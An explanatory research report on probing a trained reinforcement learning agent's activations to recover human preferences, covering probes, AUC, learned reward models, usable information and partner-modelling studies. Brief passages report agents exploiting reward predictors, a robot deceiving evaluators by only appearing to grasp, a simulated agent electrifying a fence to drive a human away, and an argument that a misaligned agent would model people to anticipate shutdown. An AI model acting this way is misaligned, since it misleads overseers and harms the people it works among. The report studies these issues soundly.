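# Recovering human preferences from the internal representations of a trained agent

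## The question and the ideas it depends on

A reinforcement learning agent is a computer system that learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. An agent that works among people may have to learn something about what those people want, even if nobody rewards it for doing so. This report is about whether researchers can extract that knowledge from the agent and use it.

Suppose a robot shares an orchard with a person, and its designers reward it only for collecting apples. The person doesn't mind losing a few apples, but if the robot takes too many, she gets angry and starts taking them back. Each apple she takes reduces the robot's reward. If the robot still ends the day with many apples, it has presumably learned to take her reactions into account. Does its neural network contain some measure of how satisfied she is? If so, could an engineer find that measure and use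 it to train a robot that keeps her satisfied?

Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, built a small simulated version of this scene and reported that the network held such a measure. A follow-up by Wichers, Volpato and colleagues (2021), *Extraction of human preferences*, found no advantage in looking inside the agent in a second, more complex environment. These two projects provide nearly all the direct evidence, so it is important to be clear about what they measured.

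### How an agent learns from reward

Training runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation from its environment, such as a camera image, and sends back an action. The environment then changes and returns a number, the reward, which is calculated by a reward function that designers choose. The agent's neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, start out random. The training algorithm isn't given the correct actions, so it uses the rewards to repeatedly adjust the weights, making actions that led to more reward more likely.

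A reward scores a single step. A value function estimates the total future reward from a state, usually giving later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose the robot gains one point for each apple it takes and loses one for each apple the person takes back, and a point counts for a tenth less with each step of delay. The robot has nine apples and is reaching for a tenth. If the person tolerates this, the total is 1. If the tenth apple makes her angry and she takes back three apples over the next three steps, the total is 1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.73, or −1.44. The immediate reward is 1 in both cases, but the total depends on how she reacts.

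An agent that estimates value well therefore needs something in its network that separates the two cases, which is the main reason to expect her preference to show up there. This could be cruder than a measure of satisfaction. If she always loses patience at ten apples, a count of apples is enough to tell the cases apart.

We can look for human preferences in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. For example, in the Atari video game experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), one network took in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Four layers of pattern detectors processed these, another layer reduced the result to 64 numbers, and a last step turned those into a single score. Everything computed between the pixels and the score is an activation. Activations change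 with each new observation, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

### Reading activations with a probe

None of those 64 numbers comes with a name attached, and an engineer who wants to know whether they carry the person's satisfaction has to test for it. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that learns to read one piece of information from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. The engineer records the activations at a number of moments, notes for each moment whether the person was satisfied, and trains the probe to predict the note from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

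$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are the numbers that the probe learns, and σ is the squeezing function. A more flexible probe adds a layer or two of its own between the activations and the output, in case the activations encode the property in a more complicated way.

The method developed in language research. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, traces it to work in 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system. A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cautions that a successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from the network, but not whether the network uses it to choose what to do. A probe might read the person's mood from the robot's network even if that part of the network has no effect on where the robot goes.

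Researchers often grade a probe by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. We can calculate an AUC by hand using six moments from the orchard.

| Moment | Was the person satisfied? | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
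| B | yes | 0.7 |
| C | no | 0.6 |
| D | yes | 0.4 |
| E | no | 0.3 |
| F | no | 0.1 |

Three satisfied moments and three unsatisfied ones make nine pairs. A and B each score above C, E and F. D scores above E and F but below C. The probe therefore orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.89. A tie would count as half. If the engineer had instead called every score above 0.5 "satisfied", the probe would have been wrong about C and D, for an accuracy of four out of six. AUC doesn't require a cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing predictors.

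The AUC also ignores everything about the scores except their order. This can be a problem if the scores are to serve as rewards, because an agent adds rewards up over time. For example, squaring every score in the table leaves the AUC at 0.89 but changes which steps earn the most reward in total. With the original scores, two steps like C earn more than one step like A followed by one like F (0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 against 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0). With the squared scores they earn less (0.72 against 0.82). Two predictors with the same AUC can therefore train an agent to do different things.

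### Learning a reward from human comparisons

The idea of using a predictor of human preferences as a reward is older than the idea of extracting one from an agent. Such a predictor is useful because for many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward function. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A designer could reward a rough measure of how well the egg is scrambled, but the robot would probably learn to maximise that measure rather than scramble the egg well. A person could watch and score every step, but an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to watch.

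Their solution was to train a second network, a preference predictor, to imitate the person's judgement. Its input is the observations and actions in a short clip of the agent's behaviour. Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts in its environment and trains on the rewards the predictor currently predicts. Software picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, calls it a tie or says she can't compare them. The predictor adjusts its weights to fit all the comparisons so far.

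People compare whole clips while the agent needs a reward at every step, so something has to connect the two. Christiano and colleagues assume that each step has a hidden score, $\hat r$, and that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 depends on the totals:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1} + e^{\sum \hat r_2}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which works like Elo ratings in chess, where a gap in points translates into a chance of winning. If the scores in clip 1 add up to 3 and those in clip 2 add up to 2, the model gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being preferred. Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. This penalty is 0.31 if she picked clip 1 and 1.31 if she picked clip 2. Over many comparisons, training adjusts the step scores until the totals match her choices as well as they can.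 The real system had some refinements, including allowing for a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

The results were good for the amount of human work involved. On simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought agents close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward. About 900, gathered in under an hour, were enough to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The basic method is still in use. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, keeps the paired clips and the Bradley–Terry model, and also has people tick the reasons for their choice.

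An agent that trains on a predictor's scores will also find the predictor's mistakes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training and then stopped updating the predictor, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. People's judgement can fail too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a plain-language account of the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping the object.

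### Why labels run short

Each human judgement of this kind is a preference label, and these labels are always few compared with the amount of experience an agent collects. In the Atari runs, the agents played for 50 million steps. People made 5,500 comparisons, each between two clips of 25 steps, so they judged at most 275,000 steps, about half of one percent of the total.

Whether that counts as a shortage depends on whose preferences are at stake. Christiano and colleagues were not very worried about it. They estimated that the labels for an Atari run cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, and they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further. Their estimate assumes that any contractor can judge a game after five minutes of play. A contractor can't supply labels for the person in the orchard, because only she can say whether she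 is satisfied. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) addresses this problem, since each user of a robot supplies only a few noisy labels.

Researchers have tried several ways around the shortage. *UBP2* (2026) lists some, such as asking only the most informative questions or starting from a reward model that has already learned similar tasks. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) replaces the human judges with AI models that can interpret images. The remedy that matters most here is to give the predictor a better starting point. A predictor that starts from raw pixels has to use its few labels to learn what an apple is, what a person is and how the two move about before it can learn anything about preferences. If another network has already learned this, the labels can all go towards learning preferences. The robotics paper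 does this by learning a shared description of states from unlabelled recordings of all its users, freezing it, and fitting only a small model on top to the labels.

How much this can save is clearest in the work of Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. They first trained a network on recorded behaviour, with no rewards in the data, to capture which states tend to follow which, and only then brought in preferences. On tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. That version went on adjusting the network during the preference stage. A version that kept the network frozen, which is closer to what a probe does, scored an average of 533 on tasks with a two-legged walker, where the best rival method managed 254. But on tasks that steer a single point towards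 a goal, the frozen version scored 69 and the best rival 338. Yang and colleagues trace the trouble on some of the point tasks to recordings that seldom visited parts of the space. A starting representation helps if it contains what the labels are about, and can do harm otherwise. (A program supplied the preferences in all these tasks by comparing true scores, so the labels were cleaner than most people's would be.)

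Wichers proposes taking the starting representation from an agent that was trained among people. Such an agent has seen far more states than anyone could label, and tracking what people would tolerate was useful to it. The predictor then takes the agent's activations as input instead of the observations.

### Two preferences and three questions

The agent's reward and the person's preference are easy to confuse. In the method of Christiano and colleagues they are meant to coincide, since the agent trains on an estimate of what the person prefers. In the orchard they differ, because the robot's reward depends on the number of apples, and the person's satisfaction affects it only through what she does when she is angry. Wichers, Volpato and colleagues deliberately begin with an agent whose reward is not aligned with the human's preference. They hope to find a representation of that preference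 inside a network trained for a different goal.

An agent can have such a representation without being friendly. In Wichers's simulation, the agent's best use for it was to switch on an electric fence just before the person came for her apples. Wichers argues that a more capable agent with bad aims would also have to understand human values, if only to anticipate when people were about to shut it down. The method for recovering the preference therefore doesn't need a well-behaved agent to start from, but a successful probe is also no evidence that the agent has good intentions.

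"Does the robot know what she wants, and can we use it?" therefore breaks up into three questions, and the answers need not agree.

1. **Is the preference represented in the agent?** A probe that ranks satisfied moments above unsatisfied ones much better than chance is evidence that it is, or at least that something closely tied to it is.

2. **Is it easier to read from the agent than from the observations?** A yes to the first question doesn't settle this one. If the person always loses patience at ten apples and the apples are in plain view, a predictor can learn to count them in the picture and has no need of the agent. An agent without memory computes its activations from the current observation alone, so they can't contain anything about her that the observation lacks. Any advantage has to lie in needing fewer labels or a simpler reader. This is the question behind Wichers's main result,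 an AUC of 0.93 from activations against 0.80 from images, with 50 labelled examples for each.

3. **Is what comes out good enough to serve as a reward?** Wichers suggests retraining the agent on the extracted predictor, and that asks much more of it than a high AUC on recorded states. The agent would start to seek out whatever scores well, including states that nobody has labelled and that the first agent seldom visited, and the predictor's scores would have to be right there too.

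## Deciding what would count as recovering a preference

Wichers's predictor did better from activations than from images, even though the network computed those activations from the images and couldn't have added anything to them. To explain this, we need to separate two ideas of information.

### Activations can't hold more than observations

In Claude Shannon's theory, the mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other. Let Y be the person's preference at some moment (satisfied or not), O the observation and H the activations. If she is satisfied half the time, we start with one bit of uncertainty about Y, and an observation that always settles the matter carries one bit about it. The data-processing inequality is a theorem about what happens when a network turns O into H:

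$$I(Y;H) \le I(Y;O)$$

To see why, suppose an engineer has found the best possible way to guess Y from the activations. Anyone with the observation and a copy of the network can compute the same activations and make the same guess, so the observation is at least as good a basis for guessing. It may be a better one, because the network can lose information about Y, for instance by ignoring the person's facial expression.

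This argument works only if O includes everything the network computes its activations from. For an agent with memory, that means the whole history of observations. Suppose half of all people tolerate ten apples and the other half only five, and a robot has worked beside one person all morning. The current image shows her next to a robot with three apples, which carries no information about which group she belongs to. But the robot's memory may hold a trace of her taking back a sixth apple, which would show that she tolerates only five. In that case, the activations hold one bit more about her preference than the image does, but no more than the full recording of the morning. An experimenter who compares such an agent's activations with single images is partly measuring the information that memory adds.

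The inequality also applies to trained agents. An agent's weights contain whatever it learned about people, but they are the same at every moment, so they can't by themselves distinguish moments when a preference is satisfied from moments when it isn't. The weights matter because they determine how the network rearranges the information in the observation, and an engineer who trains a predictor on images alone doesn't have that rearrangement.

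### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers a measure that can increase when the same information is rearranged into a more usable form. In the paper's example, an encrypted message and its decrypted text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could turn one into the other. The decrypted text is still far more useful to any real reader.

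Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as all linear probes. Each predictor pays the same logarithmic penalty that Christiano and colleagues used in training, except that logarithms to base 2 make it come out in bits. Let $L_V(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest average penalty that predictors in V can approach when they receive X, and $L_V(Y)$ the lowest they can approach when they receive nothing. The usable information is the improvement:

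$$I_V(X \to Y) = L_V(Y) - L_V(Y \mid X)$$

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality applies. If V is smaller, processing can increase it.

Suppose the orchard has two gates, each described by one bit, and the person wants exactly one of them open, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). She can't get in if both are shut, and deer can get in if both are open. All four arrangements are equally likely, and a linear probe scores each one by adding a weight for each open gate to a constant *b*.

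| Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Satisfied? | Linear probe's score | Hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shut | shut | no | b | 0 |
| open | shut | yes | b + w₁ | 1 |
| shut | open | yes | b + w₂ | 1 |
| open | open | no | b + w₁ + w₂ | 0 |

The two "yes" scores add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, and so do the two "no" scores. Whatever weights the probe learns, satisfied moments get the same average score as unsatisfied ones. The best it can do is set everything to zero and answer "50%" each time, for a penalty of one bit. It would do as well with no input at all, so the usable information is 0 bits. Its AUC is 0.5 for any choice of weights. (Accuracy would be misleading here, since a probe that answers "satisfied" unless both gates are shut is right three times out of four.)

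Suppose an agent's network contains a hidden unit that counts the open gates and subtracts two if both are open. This unit is 1 when the person is satisfied and 0 when she isn't. A linear probe with a weight of 20 and a constant of −10 gives the right answer a probability of 99.995%, and larger weights bring the penalty as close to zero as we like. The hidden unit therefore has 1 bit of usable information about her satisfaction. The mutual information is also 1 bit, both for the hidden unit and for the gates.

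The advantage disappears if we allow a better reader, because a probe with a hidden layer can compute XOR from the raw gates, and then both inputs yield 1 bit. The claim that the activations contain more usable information is therefore incomplete until we name the readers. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of V, the set of allowed readers, as a hypothesis about how a network lays out a property, and the researcher should have reasons for it that don't come from the probing results. Trying ten kinds of reader and reporting the one with the largest gap is a weak test of that hypothesis.

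*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to what a system learns in training. It discusses AlphaZero, which learned to play games from their rules, without human data. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by the classical measures AlphaZero's network contains hardly any information, yet it plays better than people do. Computation turned the short rules and algorithm into a useful network, and an agent that trains among people could likewise compute something useful from its observations.

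### How many labels, and for what target

Usable information depends on the best predictor in the set, regardless of how many labels a reader needs to find it, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. Wichers's claim, however, is about needing few labels. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) addresses this gap by proving that the data-processing inequality also fails for a learner who has to form beliefs from a limited number of examples. Processing can help such a learner even if computing power is unlimited.

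Comparing two inputs at a single number of labels can mislead, because the ranking can reverse as labels are added. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a larger version of XOR. In the orchard version, there are a hundred gates, and the person is satisfied when an odd number of the gates on her private list are open. One predictor receives a tip-off about her mood that is right 90% of the time, and a second receives the exact position of every gate. After ten labels, the first predictor is far ahead because the second is doing little better than guessing. But each label gives the second predictor an equation about which gates are on the list. A little over a hundred labels will almost certainly be enough to solve for the whole list, after which the second predictor is always right and the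 first remains at 90%.

An agent's activations could be a rough summary that is quick to learn from but limits how accurate a probe can become. Wichers compared activations with images only at 50 labels, and the ranking might reverse with more. Whitney and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how low the loss must be for the task to count as solved, then counting the labels each input needs to reach it. An older measure, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), is the number of bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the inputs. A probe that learns slowly makes the message longer, so this measure reflects the effort of learning as well as final accuracy. Whitney and colleagues object that it still depends on the size of the dataset and that its ranking of inputs can change as the dataset grows.

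The comparison between activations and observations is therefore about how hard it is to recover the preference from each, and an engineer has to choose the readers and either the target score or the number of labels before running it. For example, she might allow small neural networks for both inputs and count the labels each needs to reach an AUC of 0.9 on unseen moments. Even then the readers can't be identical, because a good reader of images needs layers that detect patterns, and a reader of activations may not.

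Each input may also make a different part of the preference easy to read. If the agent has no use for the person's facial expression, its activations may omit that while making her patience with apple-taking easy to read. A probe on the activations could then do worse than a predictor on the images, even though the activations make part of the preference easier to read. Hewitt and colleagues deal with this by training one probe on the baseline input alone and another on the baseline and the activations together, then taking the difference between their results. They used this method to measure how much the top layer of ELMo, a language model, adds to the plain word embeddings for predicting parts of speech. Their method gave 0.20 bits, whereas subtracting the result for the embeddings alone from the result for the top layer alone gave 0.16.

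### Three levels of access

All of this assumes that we have the right labels. An experimenter who programmed a simulated human knows what the right labels are, but with a real person we have to ask what the labels represent.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, we can put the agent in any situation and record what it does. With white-box access, we can also follow its internal computation. With structured white-box access, we also know which parts of the agent hold beliefs, which hold preferences, and which select actions.

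Many different programs can produce the same behaviour, and even a complete description of the program doesn't settle which parts to call beliefs and which to call preferences. Suppose two modules both take in observations and both feed the part that selects actions. We could call the first "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the other way round, and either labelling would fit the program equally well. Armstrong's remedy is to add assumptions that capture more of what we mean by the words. For example, we expect a person's preferences to change more slowly than her beliefs, which is a reason to call the module that changes more slowly "preferences".

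One of Armstrong's readers objected that there may be no such module. A system might contain quantities *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from which an observer could calculate its preferences, using a formula that isn't part of the system. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way for people to interpret an agent, but said they might still be a natural way to divide the agent up once someone has defined them well enough.

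This matters for probing because a flexible probe can itself learn the formula. In the orchard with two gates, a probe with its own hidden layer can compute her satisfaction perfectly from the positions of the gates, but nobody would conclude that the gates represent how she feels. A simpler probe can compute less, so if it succeeds, the network must have already computed more of the answer. This is a reason to use simple probes to find out what the agent has learned, though it matters less to an engineer who only wants a good predictor.

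### Why behaviour doesn't fix a preference

The agent itself has only partial, black-box access to the person, by observing what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why behaviour is less informative than it seems. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is how she gets from wants to actions, including her biases and mistakes. Observers see only the behaviour that the two produce together.

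Suppose the person takes apples back whenever the robot has ten. At least three pairs fit:

| Reward for taking apples back | Reward for leaving them | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | always picks the higher reward | takes them back |
| −1 | +1 | always picks the lower reward | takes them back |
| 0 | 0 | takes them back whatever the rewards | takes them back |

The second row describes someone who wants the robot to keep its apples but reliably acts against that wish. In a milder and more familiar version, she wants to be generous but loses her temper whenever the count reaches ten. The robot would then serve her best by helping her keep her temper, whereas on the first row it should stop at nine.

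Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. More observation wouldn't help, because they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They also show that the sensible explanation needn't be the simplest, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes the pair of planner and reward function. Turning the first row into the second takes only two minus signs. The third row needs little more than a description of her behaviour, and every pair that fits must contain enough to reproduce that behaviour. The pair we would believe is probably longer, because it has to specify when and how strongly each of her biases operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. The simplicity results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent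 one in which any chosen pair has a one-letter name.

Some of Armstrong's readers thought this too pessimistic. They argued that separating out preferences can make a description shorter, so an artificial system might discover the same division that people use. For example, when two hockey teams switch ends, an observer who has separated what the players want from how they play needs to change only one thing in the description. Armstrong answered that the division giving the shortest description may not be the one people would recognise as preferences, and that this is worth testing. I think they disagree about how much human-like structure a learner starts with, which the theorem leaves open.

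Practical methods face a less extreme version of the problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies methods that assume a particular planner and infer the reward from behaviour. Even if the assumed planner is right, several reward functions usually fit the behaviour. The assumed planner is rarely right, because most of these methods treat people as nearly optimal apart from random slips, while people also avoid risk and discount the future in ways the models leave out. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong planner led to large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate one reduced them. Good assumptions about people therefore help, but they have to come from a source other than the behaviour.

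### Opening the agent instead of the person

Looking inside a person could reveal some of what her behaviour doesn't show about her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a strong hand and calling his bet. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a follow-up essay, suggests that she may want money and expect to win, or want Bob's affection and expect to lose. Suppose we can read the program that Alice runs. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's confident manner and call if it is below one half. Both programs would call in this hand, but we could learn what Alice wants by reading hers, provided that a variable called "chance of winning" really is her estimate of that chance.

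In the orchard, the engineer examines the robot's network but not the person's brain. This weakens the objection that preferences may exist only in an onlooker's description, because the robot is itself an onlooker. Even if no part of the person's brain corresponds to "how satisfied she is", the robot's network may contain a quantity that does, because a compact summary of her mood is useful for predicting what she will do next.

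But the robot's evidence about her is her behaviour, so it faces the same ambiguity. All three rows of the table predict that she takes the apples back at ten, so they imply the same future rewards for the robot, and training on those rewards doesn't favour any of them. The robot's network might still represent one row because of its architecture or the accidents of training, or it might represent none of them and contain only the rule "at ten apples, she takes them back". Access to the network can reveal which of these happened, but not whether the robot resolved the ambiguity correctly.

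The labels resolve some of the ambiguity. If the person marks the moments when she is satisfied, the engineer trains the probe to find whatever in the activations matches her marks, and so assumes that they express what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because observation alone can't supply them. They also mention evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions. Our quick-tempered person might mark a moment as unsatisfactory at noon and regret the mark by evening.

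Wichers's simulated human avoids these difficulties. He labelled each moment 0 if the human was angry or the fence had scared it away, and 1 otherwise. In this program, anger leads directly to taking apples, so what the human does closely matches what it wants. A high AUC there is evidence that a probe can read a state that drives behaviour, but much weaker evidence that a probe could find a preference that someone's behaviour hides.

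### Four claims, from weak to strong

Researchers disagree about how much an internal state must do to count as a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term. They distinguish whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, signals from the retina carry the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a linear decoder could extract it.

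Some philosophers use stricter criteria. Those Harding proposed in 2023 require that the system use the information for its task and that the activations be capable of misrepresenting the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts these criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation requirement, on the grounds that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself.

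For the orchard, we can avoid the argument over the word by stating which of four claims an experiment supports.

1. The preference is decodable from the activations. A probe ranks unseen satisfied moments above unsatisfied ones better than chance. This is a low bar, and in Wichers's experiment the raw images cleared it too. Even a network with random weights can clear it if it passes along enough of the image.

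2. The preference is decodable with fewer labels than from the observations. The engineer fixes the readers and the target in advance, and gives the observation baseline the whole history if the agent has memory. If the claim holds, the agent saves people work. The saving could still come from a tidy count of apples that happens to track her mood.

3. The agent uses the information to choose its actions. Support for this has to come from intervening on the network and watching what the agent does. It doesn't follow from the second claim, and it can be true when the second is false, because a network might use a preference in a form that is no easier to read than the image.

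4. The predictor stays right in new situations. If the person comes to tolerate twelve apples, or a different person takes her place, a predictor that had learned to count to ten will fail and one that had learned to read her mood may not. A reward function needs at least this much, as well as scores of the right size.

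## Choosing a setting in which the agent has reason to learn the preference

A probe can only find what the agent's network computes, so an experimenter needs a setting in which training gives the agent some reason to track what a person wants. In *Extraction of human preferences*, Wichers, Volpato and colleagues argued that an agent with any objective in the real world will probably have to learn human preferences to do well, because the real world has people in it. Wichers had also drawn an analogy with evolution, suggesting that an agent's network might come to represent people's emotions, as human brains did.

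Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The agent's reward depends on what people do.
2. What people do depends on what they want.
3. An agent that anticipates what people want will therefore earn more than one that doesn't.
4. Training finds the strategy that earns more, and the agent's network ends up with a representation of what people want.

Each step holds in some settings and fails in others.

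### When knowing what she wants is worth something

The person in the orchard may hate the noise of the robot's motors. If she never does anything about it, her annoyance doesn't affect how many apples the robot keeps, so training gives the robot no reason to represent it. Wichers tested a related case with a control agent that was not penalized when the simulated human took apples. The human's state was harder to read from this agent (AUC 0.79) than from the penalized agent (AUC 0.93).

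Even if the robot loses apples because of her reactions, it may not benefit from predicting them. Suppose the robot can carry ten apples. Half of all people let it take ten, and the other half tolerate five and take some back if it takes more. The table gives the average number of apples the robot keeps in a day.

| What an angry person does | Robot always stops at five | Robot always takes ten | Robot knows her limit |
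|---|---|---|---|
| takes back eight apples | 5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| takes back one apple | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If an angry person takes back eight apples, the robot gains 1.5 apples a day by knowing her limit. If she takes back only one, the robot gains nothing by knowing it, because its best plan is to take ten from everyone, even though her wants still affect her actions and her actions still affect the reward. The robot could also avoid needing to know her limit by working at the far end of the orchard, where she never goes.

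Wichers designed his environment so that knowing the human's preference helps the agent earn more reward. The agent loses reward at every step while the electric fence is on, and the fence switches itself off after scaring the human away. The agent therefore loses more reward than necessary if it turns the fence on too early, and loses apples if it turns it on too late.

Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, studied the value of such predictions directly. Their agents competed for food on a small grid and could see only part of it. Some agents had an extra network built to predict where the opponent was heading. This network helped against an unfamiliar opponent that was also looking for food, but not on maps where food was plentiful or against an opponent that simply followed the agent around. The follower's goal never changed, so the agent had nothing to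 work out.

### A trigger can be enough

Even if the robot benefits from knowing the person's limit, it needs only a rule such as "at ten apples, she takes some back", which doesn't involve her satisfaction. A richer setting might change this. Imagine that three things make her angry (too many missing apples, trampled seedlings and noise after dark), and that when she is angry she takes apples back, shuts the gate and stops charging the robot's battery. A robot with a separate rule for each pairing of a cause with a reaction needs nine rules. A robot that keeps a running estimate of her anger needs only six: three for what raises the estimate and three for how she reacts. A network won't necessarily learn the version with fewer rules, but in this setting that version at least has an advantage.

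The two environments in the 2021 follow-up were simpler. In the apple world, the human preference was the number of apples at which the simulated human reacted. In the other, based on the video game Doom, a monster played the human, and the "preference" was whether it was attacking the agent or an infected marine. An agent could track a threshold or the target of an attack without representing anything like how satisfied someone is. A successful probe in either environment would therefore be weak evidence that agents learn what someone wants rather than what triggers their behavior.

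### Habits that replace reading people

The last step of the argument assumes that training will produce an agent that infers what people want if doing so increases its reward. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, found a case where agents learned a shortcut instead. They put three agents in a two-dimensional world with three landmarks and rewarded them for covering every landmark without colliding. One way to succeed is to watch where the others are going and take the remaining landmark.

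The agents developed favourite landmarks instead. In one typical training run, among episodes in which the agents covered all three landmarks, agent 1 took landmark 1 in 74%, agent 2 took landmark 2 in 75%, and agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99%. Matiisen and colleagues then paired each agent with two simple agents that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. Agent 3's group covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when its favourite was free, but in 5% and 2% when the free landmark was one of the other two.

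These habits also make probing meaningless. A probe that always predicts "landmark 3" for agent 3 would be right 99% of the time in those episodes without using the activations. To prevent this, Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the agents at the start of each episode so that none could rely on a particular partner's habit. A linear probe on the first hidden layer of these agents predicted another agent's final landmark with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and did better than a linear probe on the observations. The shuffled agents were also about as successful with the fixed-landmark partners as with each other. Training with several versions of each partner, each with different initial weights and training samples, didn't fix the problem, because variety among partners helps only if it breaks the habit.

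Another obstacle is that an estimate of what someone wants is useless until it is roughly right. When Petran and Edelkamp trained their prediction network and action-choosing network together from scratch, the early predictions were close to noise. The action-choosing network learned to ignore them and rarely recovered, so Petran and Edelkamp had to train the prediction network first. An agent that has to develop its own estimate of what a person wants may have the same problem.

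### Partner models in a shared kitchen

The closest test of the whole argument concerns a partner's abilities rather than preferences. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent would learn to represent its partner if neither its design nor its reward explicitly required it to.

The setting is Overcooked-AI, a simplified cooking game in which two players share a small kitchen and receive the same reward for each soup they deliver. One job is to put ingredients in the pot and the other is to serve the soup. The partner has a separate, already trained network for each job. The experimenters set how many steps the partner must wait between actions on each job, so a partner might be quick with ingredients and slow at serving. The learning agent can't see these waiting times, but it has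 an extra action for choosing which job the partner works on.

The learning agent is a recurrent network, which at each step combines the new observation with a memory of 128 numbers that summarise the episode so far. During training, each partner's two waiting times came independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, which makes 36 kinds of partner. In the tests they came from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. The agent delivered more soups than either a network without memory or a recurrent network trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at.

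To find out what the memory contained, Mon-Williams and colleagues ran trained agents with 46 partners in five kitchens, with 20 random starts for each combination. They averaged the memory over the steps up to a given time and trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each job. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, which makes sense because the agent hadn't yet seen its partner do anything. Accuracy rose as the episode went on. The increase was largest for the agent that had trained with varied partners and could assign their jobs, smaller for the agent that had trained with only one partner, and smallest for an agent that had met the full variety of partners but couldn't influence what they did.

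This last result matters most for the instrumental argument. The agent without influence shared its partner's reward, so its reward still depended on how fast the partner was, but it had less use for knowing that speed. So besides a reward that depends on other people's behaviour, the agent needs a choice whose best answer differs from person to person. The learner's own speed had a similar effect. It normally waited two steps between actions. When the experimenters made it faster, it settled on a strategy that ignored the partner, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn an effective strategy.

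In another experiment, the partner changed halfway through a 600-step episode from fast at ingredients and slow at serving to the reverse. Soup production fell and then recovered, and the agent moved the new partner mostly to serving. Its memory also shifted towards the states it had in ordinary episodes with that kind of partner. This is better evidence of a working partner model than the probes alone, because behaviour and memory changed together. (The agent had trained with such switches in about half of its episodes.)

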